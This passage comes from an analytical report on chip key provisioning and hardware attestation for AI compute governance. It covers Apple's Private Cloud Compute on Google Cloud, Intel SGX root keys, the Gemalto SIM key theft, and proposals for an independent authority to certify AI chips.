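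The deployment uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, as NVIDIA confirms, rather than TPUs. Apple has trained its own models on TPUs since 2024, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*. Apple does not explain the choice, but it makes the trust problem easier because the main processors come from companies that do not run the data center.

The Intel and NVIDIA chips use *confidential computing*, in which the hardware isolates a program and its data from the machine's operator. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential audits of AI models, points out that this protection depends on nobody else, especially the cloud provider, knowing the chip's secrets. Google, the cloud provider here, has no obvious way to learn the secrets in another company's chips. If the same service ran on TPUs, the chips would be Google's own.

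Apple keeps what it calls an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks. Like the hash tree proposed for TSMC's list of chip IDs, it would reveal any deleted or altered entry. A modified server swapped in for a listed one would need its own entry or would have to pass as the original. If investigators later found a bad batch of processors, Apple could look up which servers had contained them.

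InfoQ reports that Apple tracks every physical component independently of Google's own attestation, but Apple's announcement does not specify who reads each component's identity or whether Apple's staff see the hardware before it is recorded in the ledger. If Google supplies the entries, the ledger prevents Google from changing them later but does not prove that they were accurate when added. Apple also did not promise to let outsiders read the ledger, though it planned to publish more detail in its security guide later in 2026.

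Apple retains control of the software, and its devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved. Apple applies its transparency rules to everything from firmware to applications, including the *host software* that manages the physical machine. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software to meet these rules, so outsiders can examine code that a cloud company would normally keep private. Apple started without all of these protections and planned to phase in the full set over the summer of 2026.

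### Two roots of trust

If a compromised component could leak user data, Apple also requires the attestation of its software to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who stole one chip's private key could then forge only part of the evidence.

The benefit depends on how the two roots fit together. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of compromise, and the two fail independently. If both must vouch for the same component, an attacker has to defeat both:

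0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If each root vouches for a different component, and either component could leak the data, the attacker needs only one:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02, or 1 in 50

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that the Google Cloud deployment adds independent hardware roots but also enlarges the set of vendors, firmware and supply chains that users must trust. The calculation shows that extra vendors reduce the risk where their evidence overlaps and increase it where each protects a separate part. Apple's announcement implies overlap for the most sensitive components but does not list which components each root covers.

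Even overlapping roots help only if they can fail separately. In general,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the two roots fail independently, the second has a 1 percent chance of failing when the first does. If half of the first root's failures had a cause that would also defeat the second, that chance would rise to about 50 percent, and the chance of losing both would be 1 in 200. Adding the second root would then halve the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold.

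Two vendors can easily share a weakness. They might use the same foundry or packager, so one dishonest contractor could interfere with both chips. They might also build on the same design. NVIDIA and Google both helped found Caliptra, and a flaw in Caliptra's circuits could affect chips from different companies. One government might also have legal power over both vendors. Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American, which might not trouble an American regulator but would give a Chinese verifier reason not to treat them as fully independent.

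Two roots also don't protect against a bug in the approved software, because both would correctly show that the approved software was running. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that an outside researcher found a serious flaw in PCC's genuine software.

A verifier should also exclude any root that belongs to the company under suspicion. If Apple worries that Google might cheat, evidence from an Intel chip and a Titan chip counts as one independent root, because Google makes Titan. Evidence from Intel and NVIDIA chips would count as two. This rule would be hard to satisfy for a TPU, because Google controls Titan and presumably the root of trust inside the TPU. A regulator examining Google could count neither. The AMD processor that hosts TPU 8tx might count as an independent root for the host's software, but it probably relies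 on a certificate from Google to recognize a genuine TPU.

Another company can also check the attestation after the chip has signed it. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for analyzing pooled data, can have Intel verify attestations before they release their encryption keys. Customers then don't have to rely on Google to decide whether an attestation is valid. On an Intel processor, however, Intel both makes the chip and verifies its attestation, so customers still have to trust Intel.

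### What a regulator could reuse

For location reports, the most useful part of Apple's process is the link between a certificate and a particular sealed server, because a timing check fails if the operator can copy the private key to a computer at the claimed site. Hardware imaging, a tamper switch and an inspection before certification would make copying harder for anyone except the chip's designer. They would not show where the server is today. A tamper switch detects someone opening the case, but presumably not someone moving the whole server to another city.

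PCC does not currently seem to offer proof of where it processes requests. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer's post on Apple's developer forum, asks what evidence of this users would have. Apple's announcement of the Google Cloud expansion describes evidence about hardware and software, but not about location. To check location, a regulator could combine a ledger entry with signed timing checks, as long as the ledger recorded each server's public key.

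The transparency log would be more helpful for usage reports. A regulator could accept meter readings only from servers whose software appeared in the log, just as phones send requests only to those servers. Experts could then inspect the program that produced the reading. The developer would still write the software, but if the server's certificate was accurate, it could not secretly show inspectors one version and run another. PCC already allows only audited logs and metrics, of types Apple has specified in advance, to leave a server. A count of operations could be one of those metrics, and it would not reveal what any user had asked.

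A regulator needs to know whether the list contains every machine, but Apple only needs to know whether the machine about to receive a request is on it. Apple's ledger covers only the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, and Apple has no reason to care about the other servers in the building, so even a perfect ledger of that fleet would reveal nothing about a TPU cluster next door.

Apple can also enforce its rules by withholding data. Its phones send data only to servers with valid certificates, and PCC servers check one another on the phones' behalf. An unregistered server is therefore useless for PCC, which gives Google a commercial reason to register every machine it wants Apple to use. This power is limited because Apple might find it hard to leave Google. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, argues that Apple needed Google's AI technology and designed the privacy system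 around that dependence. But Apple can still stop sending requests to a suspicious server immediately, without proving to a court that anything is wrong.

A regulator has no such built-in way to enforce certification, because a training run does not need a phone's approval and an unregistered TPU calculates as fast as a registered one. A government could refuse to buy cloud services that run on uncertified chips, but that would give developers a reason to certify only the machines they use for government customers, not the ones they use to train their own models.

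## Keys held by an outside supplier in Intel SGX and SIM cards

Apple's service on Google Cloud relies partly on processors from Intel, which does not run the data center. Mobile phone networks have used a similar division for much longer. Specialist suppliers put secret keys into SIM cards, and network operators use them to recognize subscribers. In both systems, the company that installs the keys doesn't operate the equipment, which is the separation a regulator would want for AI chips. But in both, suppliers hold copies of the secrets.

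### Two root keys in every processor

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) are a form of confidential computing. They let a program run in an *enclave*, a region of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Before trusting an enclave on someone else's computer, a customer needs proof that it is running on a genuine Intel processor.

Each SGX processor has two root keys, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper by Intel engineers (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021). The root provisioning key lets the processor prove that it is genuine, and Intel keeps a copy of it. The root seal key protects data that an enclave stores for later use. In a tutorial, Intel (2015) said that it generates a unique key for each processor, fuses it into the processor during manufacturing and keeps a database of these keys.

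Intel gives a different account of the seal key in a support article. It says the manufacturing process generates this key at random and burns it into the fuses, and that Intel then removes all traces of the key from its systems. The article responds to the complaint that customers can't confirm this, but gives them no way to check. If the processor generated the key itself, as a Titan chip does, Intel would presumably have no traces to remove.

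| | Root provisioning key | Root seal key |
|---|---|---|
| Does Intel keep a copy? | Yes | Intel states that it does not |
| Main use | Proving to outsiders that the processor is genuine | Encrypting data that enclaves store |
| What a thief could do with a copy | Sign reports as that processor | Decrypt stored data, given some further values |

The key Intel keeps is the one that matters for location or usage reports. Intel, or anyone who stole its key database, could sign a false report while posing as any SGX processor.

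According to Jackson's master's thesis, which draws on Intel's publications, a hardware security module generates the provisioning keys at an offline site called the Intel Key Generation Facility. Intel delivers the keys to its factories, where production equipment writes them into the processors' fuses. The facility also sends values derived from each key to Intel's online servers, which later use them to recognize the processor. This should keep the provisioning keys off machines connected to the internet, but the factories' production systems presumably have to handle them.

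Jackson adds that the fuses hold the keys in encrypted form. Fuses are large compared with the rest of the circuit, so a laboratory can read them fairly cheaply by taking the chip apart.

### How a processor gets its certificate

The processor derives a signing key from its root provisioning key. Intel calls it the Provisioning Certification Key, or PCK. In simplified form,

PCK = *F*(*K*, *v*)

where *K* is the root provisioning key and *v* identifies the security version of the processor's internal code. Intel also has *K*, so it can do the same calculation and issue a certificate for the matching public key. The server downloads this certificate. Cloud operators usually fetch certificates in bulk and store them locally, so their servers don't have to contact Intel while they are running.

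The PCK then certifies an *attestation key*, which signs the reports. A customer checks the attestation key's signature on a report, then the PCK's signature on the attestation key, then Intel's certificate for the PCK.

In this process the chip never sends a certificate request. Caliptra's designers worried that someone in a factory could submit a request for a key made on a laptop. That attack doesn't work here because Intel calculates the public key from its own records. However, Intel has to store a secret for every processor, which Caliptra's method avoids.

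Servers with several processors need an extra step, because all the processors have to share one identity. They create new keys when somebody first assembles and starts the server, and Intel has never seen those keys. Intel describes the registration process in its technical documentation:

1. The processors check one another and agree on random *platform keys*.
2. They produce a manifest that describes the server. Each processor signs it with a key derived from its own hardware key. The manifest also contains the platform keys, encrypted so that only the registration service can read them.
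3. Intel's registration service checks the signatures against its database of certificates for individual processors. It refuses the server if a certificate is missing or revoked, or if the processors don't belong together.
4. If everything matches, the service records the server and can issue its certificate.

A refused server can still run enclaves, but it can't prove to outsiders that it is doing so.

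Intel's database is close to the registry that a regulator would want, since Intel issues a certificate for every processor of this type. The registration records are less useful for counting, because an owner can reset a server and register it again, which gives the same processors a second platform identity. A regulator that counted platforms would count 2,000 if 1,000 servers had each been registered twice, so it should count the processors' own identifiers instead. An owner can also leave a server unregistered, in which case Intel knows only that it made the processors.

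A regulator could not easily run its own registration service alongside Intel's. Each service learns the platform keys, so Johnson and colleagues let a server use only one service at a time. Switching services means deleting those keys and starting again. The regulator would have to replace Intel's service and hold the keys itself.

### From Intel's answers to Intel's certificates

When SGX was new, customers checked a report by sending it to the Intel Attestation Service, which verified whether it came from a genuine enclave. The processors signed reports using Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a method that proves a signature came from one of a group of genuine processors without revealing which one.

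EPID protected the privacy of people using SGX on their own computers, but anonymity would be a serious problem for a regulator counting chips, because 500 fully anonymous reports could come from 500 processors or from one processor reporting 500 times.

Large companies wanted to check reports themselves. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (December 2018) introduced software for building independent checking services and a way for owners to retrieve their processors' certificates. A verifier using these certificates can check a report's signatures without asking Intel, though it still needs current lists of revoked certificates and security versions.

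Intel dropped EPID from its main line of server processors with the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips. Data center customers had moved to certificates because these gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure, according to an Intel support article last reviewed in October 2022. Intel shut down the old service on April 2, 2025, explaining that many of the products using it were past the end of their servicing life.

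SGX now supports only the certificate method, according to Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*. Customers can check reports on their own premises, even without an internet connection, or use Intel Trust Authority, a newer online service. Intel still issues the certificates, publishes the revocation lists and runs the registration service for servers with several processors.

After this change, a bank can decide for itself whether to accept a report, but it still relies on Intel's word that the key behind the report belongs to a real processor. The change is useful when the verifier and Intel are in rival countries. A Chinese inspector, for example, could check an SGX report without showing it to an American company. But the inspector would still have no protection if Intel, perhaps under orders from its government, issued a certificate for a processor that didn't exist.

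### A chip maker that does not run the cloud

SGX uses developer-held provisioning, as Titan does, because Intel designs the processors, holds the provisioning keys and signs the certificates. A cloud customer still gets stronger evidence from SGX than from a cloud company's own chip, because Intel doesn't operate the server.

Suppose a hospital rents an SGX server to analyze patient records. The cloud operator controls the building, the network and the operating system, so it could try to run the hospital's program on an unprotected machine and read the records. To hide this, it would need a signature that traces back to Intel. If the processors and their keys are secure, the operator can't produce that signature alone and would have to persuade Intel to help or steal a key from Intel.

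Johnson and colleagues describe why cloud operators like this arrangement. Most want to host other companies' work without having access to it, and to tell customers they don't have to trust the operator. A hospital is more likely to move its records to the cloud if the cloud company's employees can't read them. The operator also has less to lose from a security breach.

Intel has its own conflict of interest because cloud companies buy its processors, and TSMC has a similar one with the companies whose chips it makes. But Intel sells to many competing operators, and one proven forgery would make its certificates less valuable to all of them, so it would risk a great deal by helping one customer cheat.

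The operator might instead attack the processor directly, and installing the keys securely does not prevent this. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys from genuine processors.

If the hospital instead rented an in-house chip, such as a TPU in Google's data center, Google would run the machine and presumably also certify the chip. Google could then deceive the hospital without another company's help. Having the TPU generate its own secret would be safer than storing a copy at Intel, but the hospital would still have evidence from only one company.

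Intel would be in Google's position if it trained large models on its own processors and had to report on them to a regulator. A regulator might reasonably accept Intel's certificates for servers at Google but reject them for servers at Intel, because whether a company's certificates are good evidence depends on what it is certifying and for whom.

### Certificates for other companies' chips

Intel has also designed a way to certify chips that contractors finish in their own plants. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe an outside office, the Certificate Generation Facility, that would handle public keys but no manufacturing secrets.

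During testing, the contractor's plant reads the chip's public key and puts it in a manifest with the chip's identifier. The plant signs the manifest and sends it to the facility, which prepares a certificate request and passes it to a certificate authority. The signed certificate goes back to the plant, where staff write it into the chip. The process then physically disables access to the part of the chip that stores the certificate.

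The facility can run the certificate authority itself, using hardware security modules in a secure site cut off from outside networks, or the customer can supply its own. This choice would matter more to a regulator than the rest of the process, because if Google used such a facility but supplied its own certificate authority, it could still certify any key it liked. Google would need to get the facility to certify a false key only if the facility held the sole signing key.

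That might not be difficult, because the facility never sees the chip and relies on the manifest's signature. The regulator would still need a witness in the plant, as with Caliptra's certificate requests.

The chip's secret may also have existed outside the chip. Chowdhury and colleagues favor keys that come from physical variations in the chip, but they also allow the Intel Key Generation Facility to make keys in advance, which they describe as cost-effective. In that case, another part of Intel would have held all the secrets, even though the certificate office held none. A regulator shouldn't conclude that nobody has a copy of the private keys just because the certificate process uses only public keys.

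### The shared secret in a SIM card

For SIM cards, somebody outside the card must have a copy. A SIM is a small security chip that identifies a subscriber to a mobile network, and the card and the network traditionally share one secret, *K*, usually 128 bits long. When a phone connects, the network sends a random number *n*, and both sides calculate

response = *A*(*K*, *n*)

session key = *B*(*K*, *n*)

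The network accepts the card if its response matches the network's own result. The phone and the network then use the session key, or further keys derived from it, to encrypt their radio traffic. An eavesdropper who has *K* can record *n*, which is sent unencrypted, and calculate the same session key. This also works on recordings made years earlier, and neither the subscriber nor the network would notice.

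The supplier usually makes the secret. The network operator orders a batch of cards and assigns a range of subscriber numbers. The supplier generates a secret for each number, writes it into a card at a *personalization* site, and adds it to a file with the card's serial number. Before sending this file to the operator, the supplier should encrypt it with a key that both companies have. The operator then loads the secrets into the system that checks subscribers' identities. The secrets for a million cards take up only 16 megabytes, so an employee could send them as an email attachment.

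### The attack on Gemalto

In February 2015, Scahill and Begley reported in *The Great SIM Heist*, an article for the news site The Intercept, that American and British intelligence agencies had stolen SIM keys in bulk. The article relied on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American agency, the NSA. The main target was Gemalto, a company based in the Netherlands that made about two billion SIM cards a year and supplied some 450 mobile operators.

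According to Scahill and Begley, the British agency GCHQ searched the private communications of people who worked for SIM suppliers and network operators to find those who handled files of keys. Some companies sent these files by email or ordinary file transfer with weak encryption or none. In one two-week trial, GCHQ collected nearly 8,000 keys that it could match to phones in ten countries. By June 2010, it had about 300,000 keys for phone users in Somalia. In one document, GCHQ also claimed that it had planted malicious software on several Gemalto computers and had access to the company's entire network.

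Gemalto replied six days after the article appeared. It said it had detected sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011 and thought an operation by the two agencies had probably happened. But it maintained that the attackers had reached only its office networks, which were separate from the systems that held keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said it was already using a secure transfer system with most customers by 2010. It also said it had never sold cards to four of the operators named in the documents, including the Somali one.

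Gemalto took only six days to rule out a large theft by two intelligence agencies five years earlier, and it had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers. Its point about Somalia is more persuasive, because it suggests that some of the stolen keys came from other suppliers. Gemalto's claim that stolen keys would expose only second-generation networks is doubtful, because third- and fourth-generation networks also derive their session keys from the shared secret. An eavesdropper on those newer networks might also need the operator's own settings for the calculation, however.

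Both accounts describe an effort to intercept keys on their way from suppliers to operators. Each transfer put many keys in one file, so the agencies didn't have to attack millions of cards one at a time. Gemalto's independence from the operators didn't protect the keys. It may have increased the risk, since one company held keys for customers in many countries.

A central store of AI chip secrets would attract the same kind of thief. An intelligence agency with a copy could make a domestic company's chips appear to be in an approved location, or sign false reports that made a foreign company look guilty. Intel's database of provisioning keys is a similar target, although no theft from it is publicly known. A file of public keys would be much less attractive to thieves, and its sender would mainly need to keep anyone from altering it.

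### Accredited sites

Network operators can't inspect every plant that makes their SIM cards, so they share the inspections through their trade association, the GSMA. Its Security Accreditation Scheme began in 2000. One branch covers sites that produce SIM cards and put secrets into them, and another covers services that manage subscriptions remotely.

The scheme accredits individual sites, so a supplier with five personalization plants needs five certificates. Two auditors from different firms visit the site on the GSMA's behalf, and the supplier pays for the audit. They examine physical security, staff screening, computer networks and the handling of keys and subscriber data. They also check how the plant tracks cards, including rejected cards it must destroy. A new site can get a provisional certificate before it begins full production, but the auditors must see live production before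 the site can get a full certificate. Certificates generally last one or two years, and then the site needs another audit.

Using two audit firms is a sensible precaution, because a careless or friendly auditor has to work with someone from the other firm. The operators, who depend on the result, also set the requirements through the GSMA. This makes the scheme more independent of the audited site than Ernst & Young's audit is of Apple, which commissions it. A regulator could use the same approach to inspect the rooms where AI chips get their keys, and many of the requirements would need little change.

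Newer phones use *eSIMs*, chips that can download a subscription after the phone leaves the factory. Each eSIM has its own private key and a certificate signed by its manufacturer. A certificate issuer approved by the GSMA authorizes the manufacturer to sign these certificates, but only if the manufacturer has an accredited site. A site that fails its audit can therefore lose business. But the manufacturer signs the certificates for individual chips itself, so the GSMA's approval does not stop it from certifying a chip that doesn't exist.

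Accreditation also can't establish that a site's list of devices is complete. An auditor might trace one batch and find that the plant made 10,000 cards, shipped 9,900 and destroyed 100. This is good evidence that the plant's counting procedure works, but it does little to rule out an unrecorded batch or unrecorded production on a night shift between two visits. SIM suppliers have little reason to hide working cards from the operator, because a card can't connect to the network if its secret is missing from the operator's system. The scheme has therefore never had to deal with a manufacturer and an operator that both want devices left off the list, and a regulator of in-house AI chips would have to plan for that case.

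## Proposals for an independent authority over AI chip keys

The GSMA's inspections work because network operators want an honest list of devices. Baker and colleagues, who study how rival states could verify an agreement on AI, instead plan for a government that gets the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user to work together against the verifier. Several security experts told the researchers that this differs from the threats they normally plan for. As of early 2025, hardly anyone was working on most of the research problems it raises.

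### What the proposals say about keys

Baker and colleagues list the secure generation of private keys among the problems that arise when the verifier trusts neither the designer nor the manufacturer, but they don't set out a procedure for it. They do suggest removing the designer's power to sign firmware through *revocation*, which makes a chip stop accepting a key. For example, a chip's fuses might hold fingerprints of two firmware keys, one belonging to Google and one to a verifier. Blowing a fuse beside Google's entry would leave only the verifier able to approve new firmware. Baker and colleagues think such a transfer may be feasible.

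They also argue that revocation keeps a stolen key from becoming a permanent weakness. That is true of firmware keys, but a device secret stored in one-time fuses is harder to replace. If that secret leaks, the verifier can revoke the chip's certificate, but must then give the chip a new identity or do without its reports.

The verifier also has to know which firmware measurement to accept, and can't simply trust the designer to supply it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and the company produce this reference value together by simulating an honest startup on a machine that keeps the company's code private.

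Inspectors could check the circuit by *delayering* a random sample of finished chips, which means removing the layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. They would compare the photographs with the layout the designer had disclosed, and separately search the disclosed design for backdoors. They would also have to confirm that the root of trust controls the chip, because a designer could include a respected open design as a decoy.

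A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, inspectors could take 100 copies and dig straight to a different layer in each, or scan only the part that holds the keys. Spreading the work across copies assumes that they are alike, so it would work for a backdoor in the masks, which would appear in every chip, but could miss an alteration to a few chips. If 1 percent of chips were altered, inspectors would have to examine about 300 whole chips for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one.

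The masks probably deserve most of the attention. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that editing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a state, whereas a backdoor added at the design stage or the foundry spreads through a whole production run. But no scan can show who knows a chip's secret, because a factory machine that kept copies of the secrets it wrote would leave no trace of this in the silicon.

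Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious system, FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small open-source computer between the chip and the outside world. This processor would check claims about the chip's work and sign them with a private key, which would be erased if anyone broke into the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues suggest building the processor from OpenTitan or Caliptra.

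They want the hardware to act as the trusted third party because they think it would be extremely difficult to find an institution that all major powers would accept. But somebody still has to install the guarantee processor's key, and the main text of their overview doesn't assign that job to anyone. Using OpenTitan or Caliptra wouldn't solve this, because both leave the certificates to whoever runs the factory process. A trusted institution would therefore still be needed to run that process.

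A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), comes closer to filling this gap. It suggests that an international body, the main member states or both oversee production. They could lock the factory's machines so that making a different design would require a representative's approval. Independent testers would check every guarantee processor. Chips would go to test sites at random, which would also protect the keys, because a developer that had corrupted one site couldn't steer particular chips to it.

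According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 has a private key that could support location checks, but it is unclear how well NVIDIA has secured it. Replacing weak chips with better ones would probably take at least two years, partly because each side would need to be sure that the other had not added a backdoor.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection is ready now. A chip registry and software-based location checks need engineering but no basic research, while meters on the chip still need research. Ansari gives the lowest rating, "speculative", to schemes in which several parties must approve a training run with their keys. The open questions Ansari lists include how to manage those keys, how to choose the signatories, and what to do when a signatory doesn't respond.

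### Four jobs for an authority

An authority could take part in provisioning the keys in at least four ways. The techniques come from published designs and existing industries, which use them for other purposes. Their use by a body that checks the developer is an extrapolation, as are the estimates of staffing and risk below.

| Job | Source of the technique | What the authority learns | What it must staff |
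|---|---|---|---|
| Install the secret | OpenTitan's injection method, Intel's root keys and SIM cards | Every chip's secret | A secure machine serving every provisioning line |
| Contribute part of the secret | Caliptra's combined method | Only its own part, plus the public key | Sealed equipment wired to every tester |
| Watch and countersign | FlexHEG's factory oversight and two-party signing | Public keys and the number of chips it saw | Sealed readers and a team of observers |
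| Certify at installation | The Open Compute Project's draft and OpenTitan's owner certificate | Public keys and where each chip was that day | Traveling inspectors |

### Installing the secret

If an authority generated every device secret, it would know how many it had issued, and the developer would not automatically receive copies. But the authority could sign as any chip, which would weaken the signatures as evidence even if it never did so. Suppose a usage report shows that Google exceeded a limit, and Google replies that the authority forged the report. A court couldn't settle the dispute from the signature, because either the chip or the authority could have made it.

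A thief who stole the stored secrets would have the same power. The authority could reduce this risk by deleting each secret after delivery. If the thief stole only the key that identifies the authority's machine to the chips, earlier chips would be safe, but the thief could install secrets they know in new chips.

The developer could still bypass the authority by signing firmware that reads out the secret, or by using the chip's built-in authentication key to request a secret for a chip that doesn't exist.

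### Contributing part of the secret

An authority that supplied one random ingredient through Caliptra's combined method would want proof that the chip had used it. Elliptic-curve signatures, a widely used type, allow a simple check, because adding two private keys gives the same result as adding their public keys:

1. The chip chooses a random number *a* and sends out the matching public key, Pub(*a*).
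2. The authority chooses a random number *v* and gives it to the chip.
3. The chip uses *d* = *a* + *v* as its private key.
4. The authority calculates Pub(*d*) = Pub(*a*) + Pub(*v*) and certifies only that public key.

The authority never learns *a*, so it can't calculate *d*. The order of the steps matters because a rigged chip that saw *v* first could choose *a* to make *d* a number the developer already knew. Caliptra derives its device key from a stored secret, so it would need a design change to use this procedure. The procedure is also hard to adapt to the quantum-resistant keys that Caliptra 2 makes.

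Delivering *v* securely is difficult. The authority could encrypt it with a temporary key from the chip, but a developer that had rigged the chip's random number generator could predict that key. Anyone at the developer who had recorded the traffic could then decrypt *v* and calculate *d*. The authority would therefore need sealed equipment connected directly to the chip, with none of the developer's computers in between.

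A thief who stole the authority's records would get only *v* and would still need *a* to sign as the chip, so theft is much less serious than when the authority holds the whole secret. But the developer could still use malicious firmware to extract the finished key, and the authority would still have to confirm that its equipment was connected to a real chip.

### Watching and countersigning

The authority could instead let the chip generate its own secret, watch the public key being read from the chip, and sign the chip's certificate alongside the developer. Verifiers would accept only certificates with both signatures, so neither party alone could certify a chip that doesn't exist.

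This job doesn't expose any device secrets, so a spy among the observers would find little worth stealing. *A Touch of Evil* (2017), a paper on building secure devices from untrusted parts, describes a trusted provisioning facility that has to guarantee only integrity, because the chips generate their secrets later. Likewise, the observers must make sure that the right program goes into real chips and that nobody changes the public keys on their way to the authority.

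People could not watch every chip. If Intel packages 3 million TPUs in 2028, as press reports suggest, a chip will leave the line about every ten seconds, day and night. The authority's own sealed reader could record the public keys while observers checked the seals and pulled chips at random for closer inspection. Keeping one observer at a post around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours. A few plants would need dozens of people, which seems affordable for an industry of this size.

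Someone who stole the authority's signing key would still need the developer's signature to certify a false chip, but this requirement would not stop the developer itself. The authority could recover from a theft without putting new secrets in the chips. It would revoke the stolen key and use a new one to sign the list of public keys it had recorded before the theft.

The developer could most easily evade the observers by provisioning chips on a second line that they didn't know about. To detect those chips, the authority would need the foundry's chip count.

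### Certifying at installation

An authority could wait until the chips reached a data center and issue its own certificates there, using the slots that the Open Compute Project is designing. Its inspectors would see the finished machine where it would run, which gives later location checks a starting point. They could also certify chips that left the factory before the authority existed. O'Gara and colleagues consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable, because companies keep installing large numbers of chips without governance features.

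Certifying a 9,600-chip TPU 8t superpod would take an inspector 40 hours at one minute per board, if each board carries four chips, as Ironwood's do. Repairs would be more troublesome. O'Gara and colleagues note that chips in large clusters fail at a non-negligible rate. If 5 percent failed each year, the operator would have to replace about nine a week. Inspectors could certify spares in advance, but they would have to seal the storeroom to prevent the operator from using the spares as extra computing power.

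Anyone who stole this authority's key could certify a chip that does not exist without the developer's help, unless verifiers also required the developer's certificate. After such a theft, the authority could sign its old list again with a new key, as with countersigning. The larger weakness is that the developer had the chip first. It might already have a copy of the secret, and certifying the matching public key would not reveal this. The developer could also keep some chips away from any building the inspectors visited.

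Countersigning at the factory and certifying at the data center would work well together. Neither requires the authority to hold chip secrets. The two lists of public keys should match, except for chips that are in transit, in storage or destroyed. Usage reports would still need a separate check on the firmware.

### Who could serve

A national agency could start soonest, because it could use existing legal powers over companies in its territory. An American agency may be enough for an American regulator examining Google, but a Chinese verifier would have little reason to accept its signature. Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a third party more readily to act in good faith, but warn that such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.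 Observers at a key station could also come from third countries.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that make the latest AI chips. Its members could require security features in every chip and support an audited registry with location checks. They would have a practical advantage over a global body because the factories would be in their territory. For the same reason, countries outside the agreement might see it as a cartel.

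An accredited company could also do the work, much as specialist suppliers put keys into SIM cards. It could hire engineers quickly and work in several countries, but it would depend on whoever paid it. Funding from a government or a levy on all chip developers would therefore be better than a contract with the developer under examination. No governance paper discussed here proposes such a company for AI chip keys, but the business model already works in the SIM and payment industries.

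Several bodies could sign jointly, so that a certificate required at least *k* of *n* signers. They could each generate a share of the signing key inside their own hardware, and no complete key would ever exist for a thief to steal. With *n* signers,

number needed to certify a false chip = *k*

number needed to block a genuine chip = *n* − *k* + 1

Under a 3-of-5 rule, three dishonest signers could certify a fake chip or block a genuine one. Under a 4-of-5 rule, it would take four to certify a fake chip, but only two to block a genuine one. Raising the threshold makes forgery harder but obstruction easier. Whether this matters depends on what a chip can do without a certificate.

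### The fear of an off switch

Developers can reasonably object that letting an outsider control keys creates a new security risk. A thief or hostile government might take over the authority, and a company could then lose the use of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Ansari describes the power to disable chips remotely as a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would not accept.

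An identity certificate need not give anyone the power to slow or stop a chip. In the licensing schemes that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip stores the license provider's public key and checks for a signed license before doing more work. If it finds no valid license, it slows down or stops. The verifier, not the chip, checks an identity certificate. If the authority refused to sign one, the TPU would calculate as fast as before, but outsiders would not accept its reports.

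Petrie and colleagues similarly argue that a version of FlexHEG limited to verification would give states no coercive power they didn't already have. In a version that also enforces rules, firmware updates would need signatures from several states. They also consider blocking any chip that has not installed an update within a set period, such as three months. Whoever signed those updates could then stop chips by refusing to sign, so an authority intended only for verification should have no part in them.

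This reply is convincing for the chip itself, but a government could still make a certificate a legal condition for operating a data center. Obstruction by two of the five signers would then be harmful again, though a company could challenge a legal order in court while its chips kept running.

The authority's presence in the factory also carries some risk. Its sealed equipment might contain a flaw, or an employee might use it to attack the chips. The developer should be able to inspect the equipment beforehand, and would more easily accept equipment that only reads public keys than equipment that writes secrets. The authority would also learn how many chips the developer makes, which the developer may want to keep from competitors.

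### What US policy asks for

US policy focuses mainly on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require protections against diversion of advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025), an unofficial record, gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

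*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill would include the measure. It was still under consideration for that bill in mid-November, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Rehman expected the final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

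The bill does not necessarily require a key in the chip. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, calls for reliable verification of whether a chip has gone somewhere illegal, and counts periodic audits at the buyer's site as a possible mechanism. Signed location signals are another option, but the quoted provisions don't specify who would install or certify the keys behind them.

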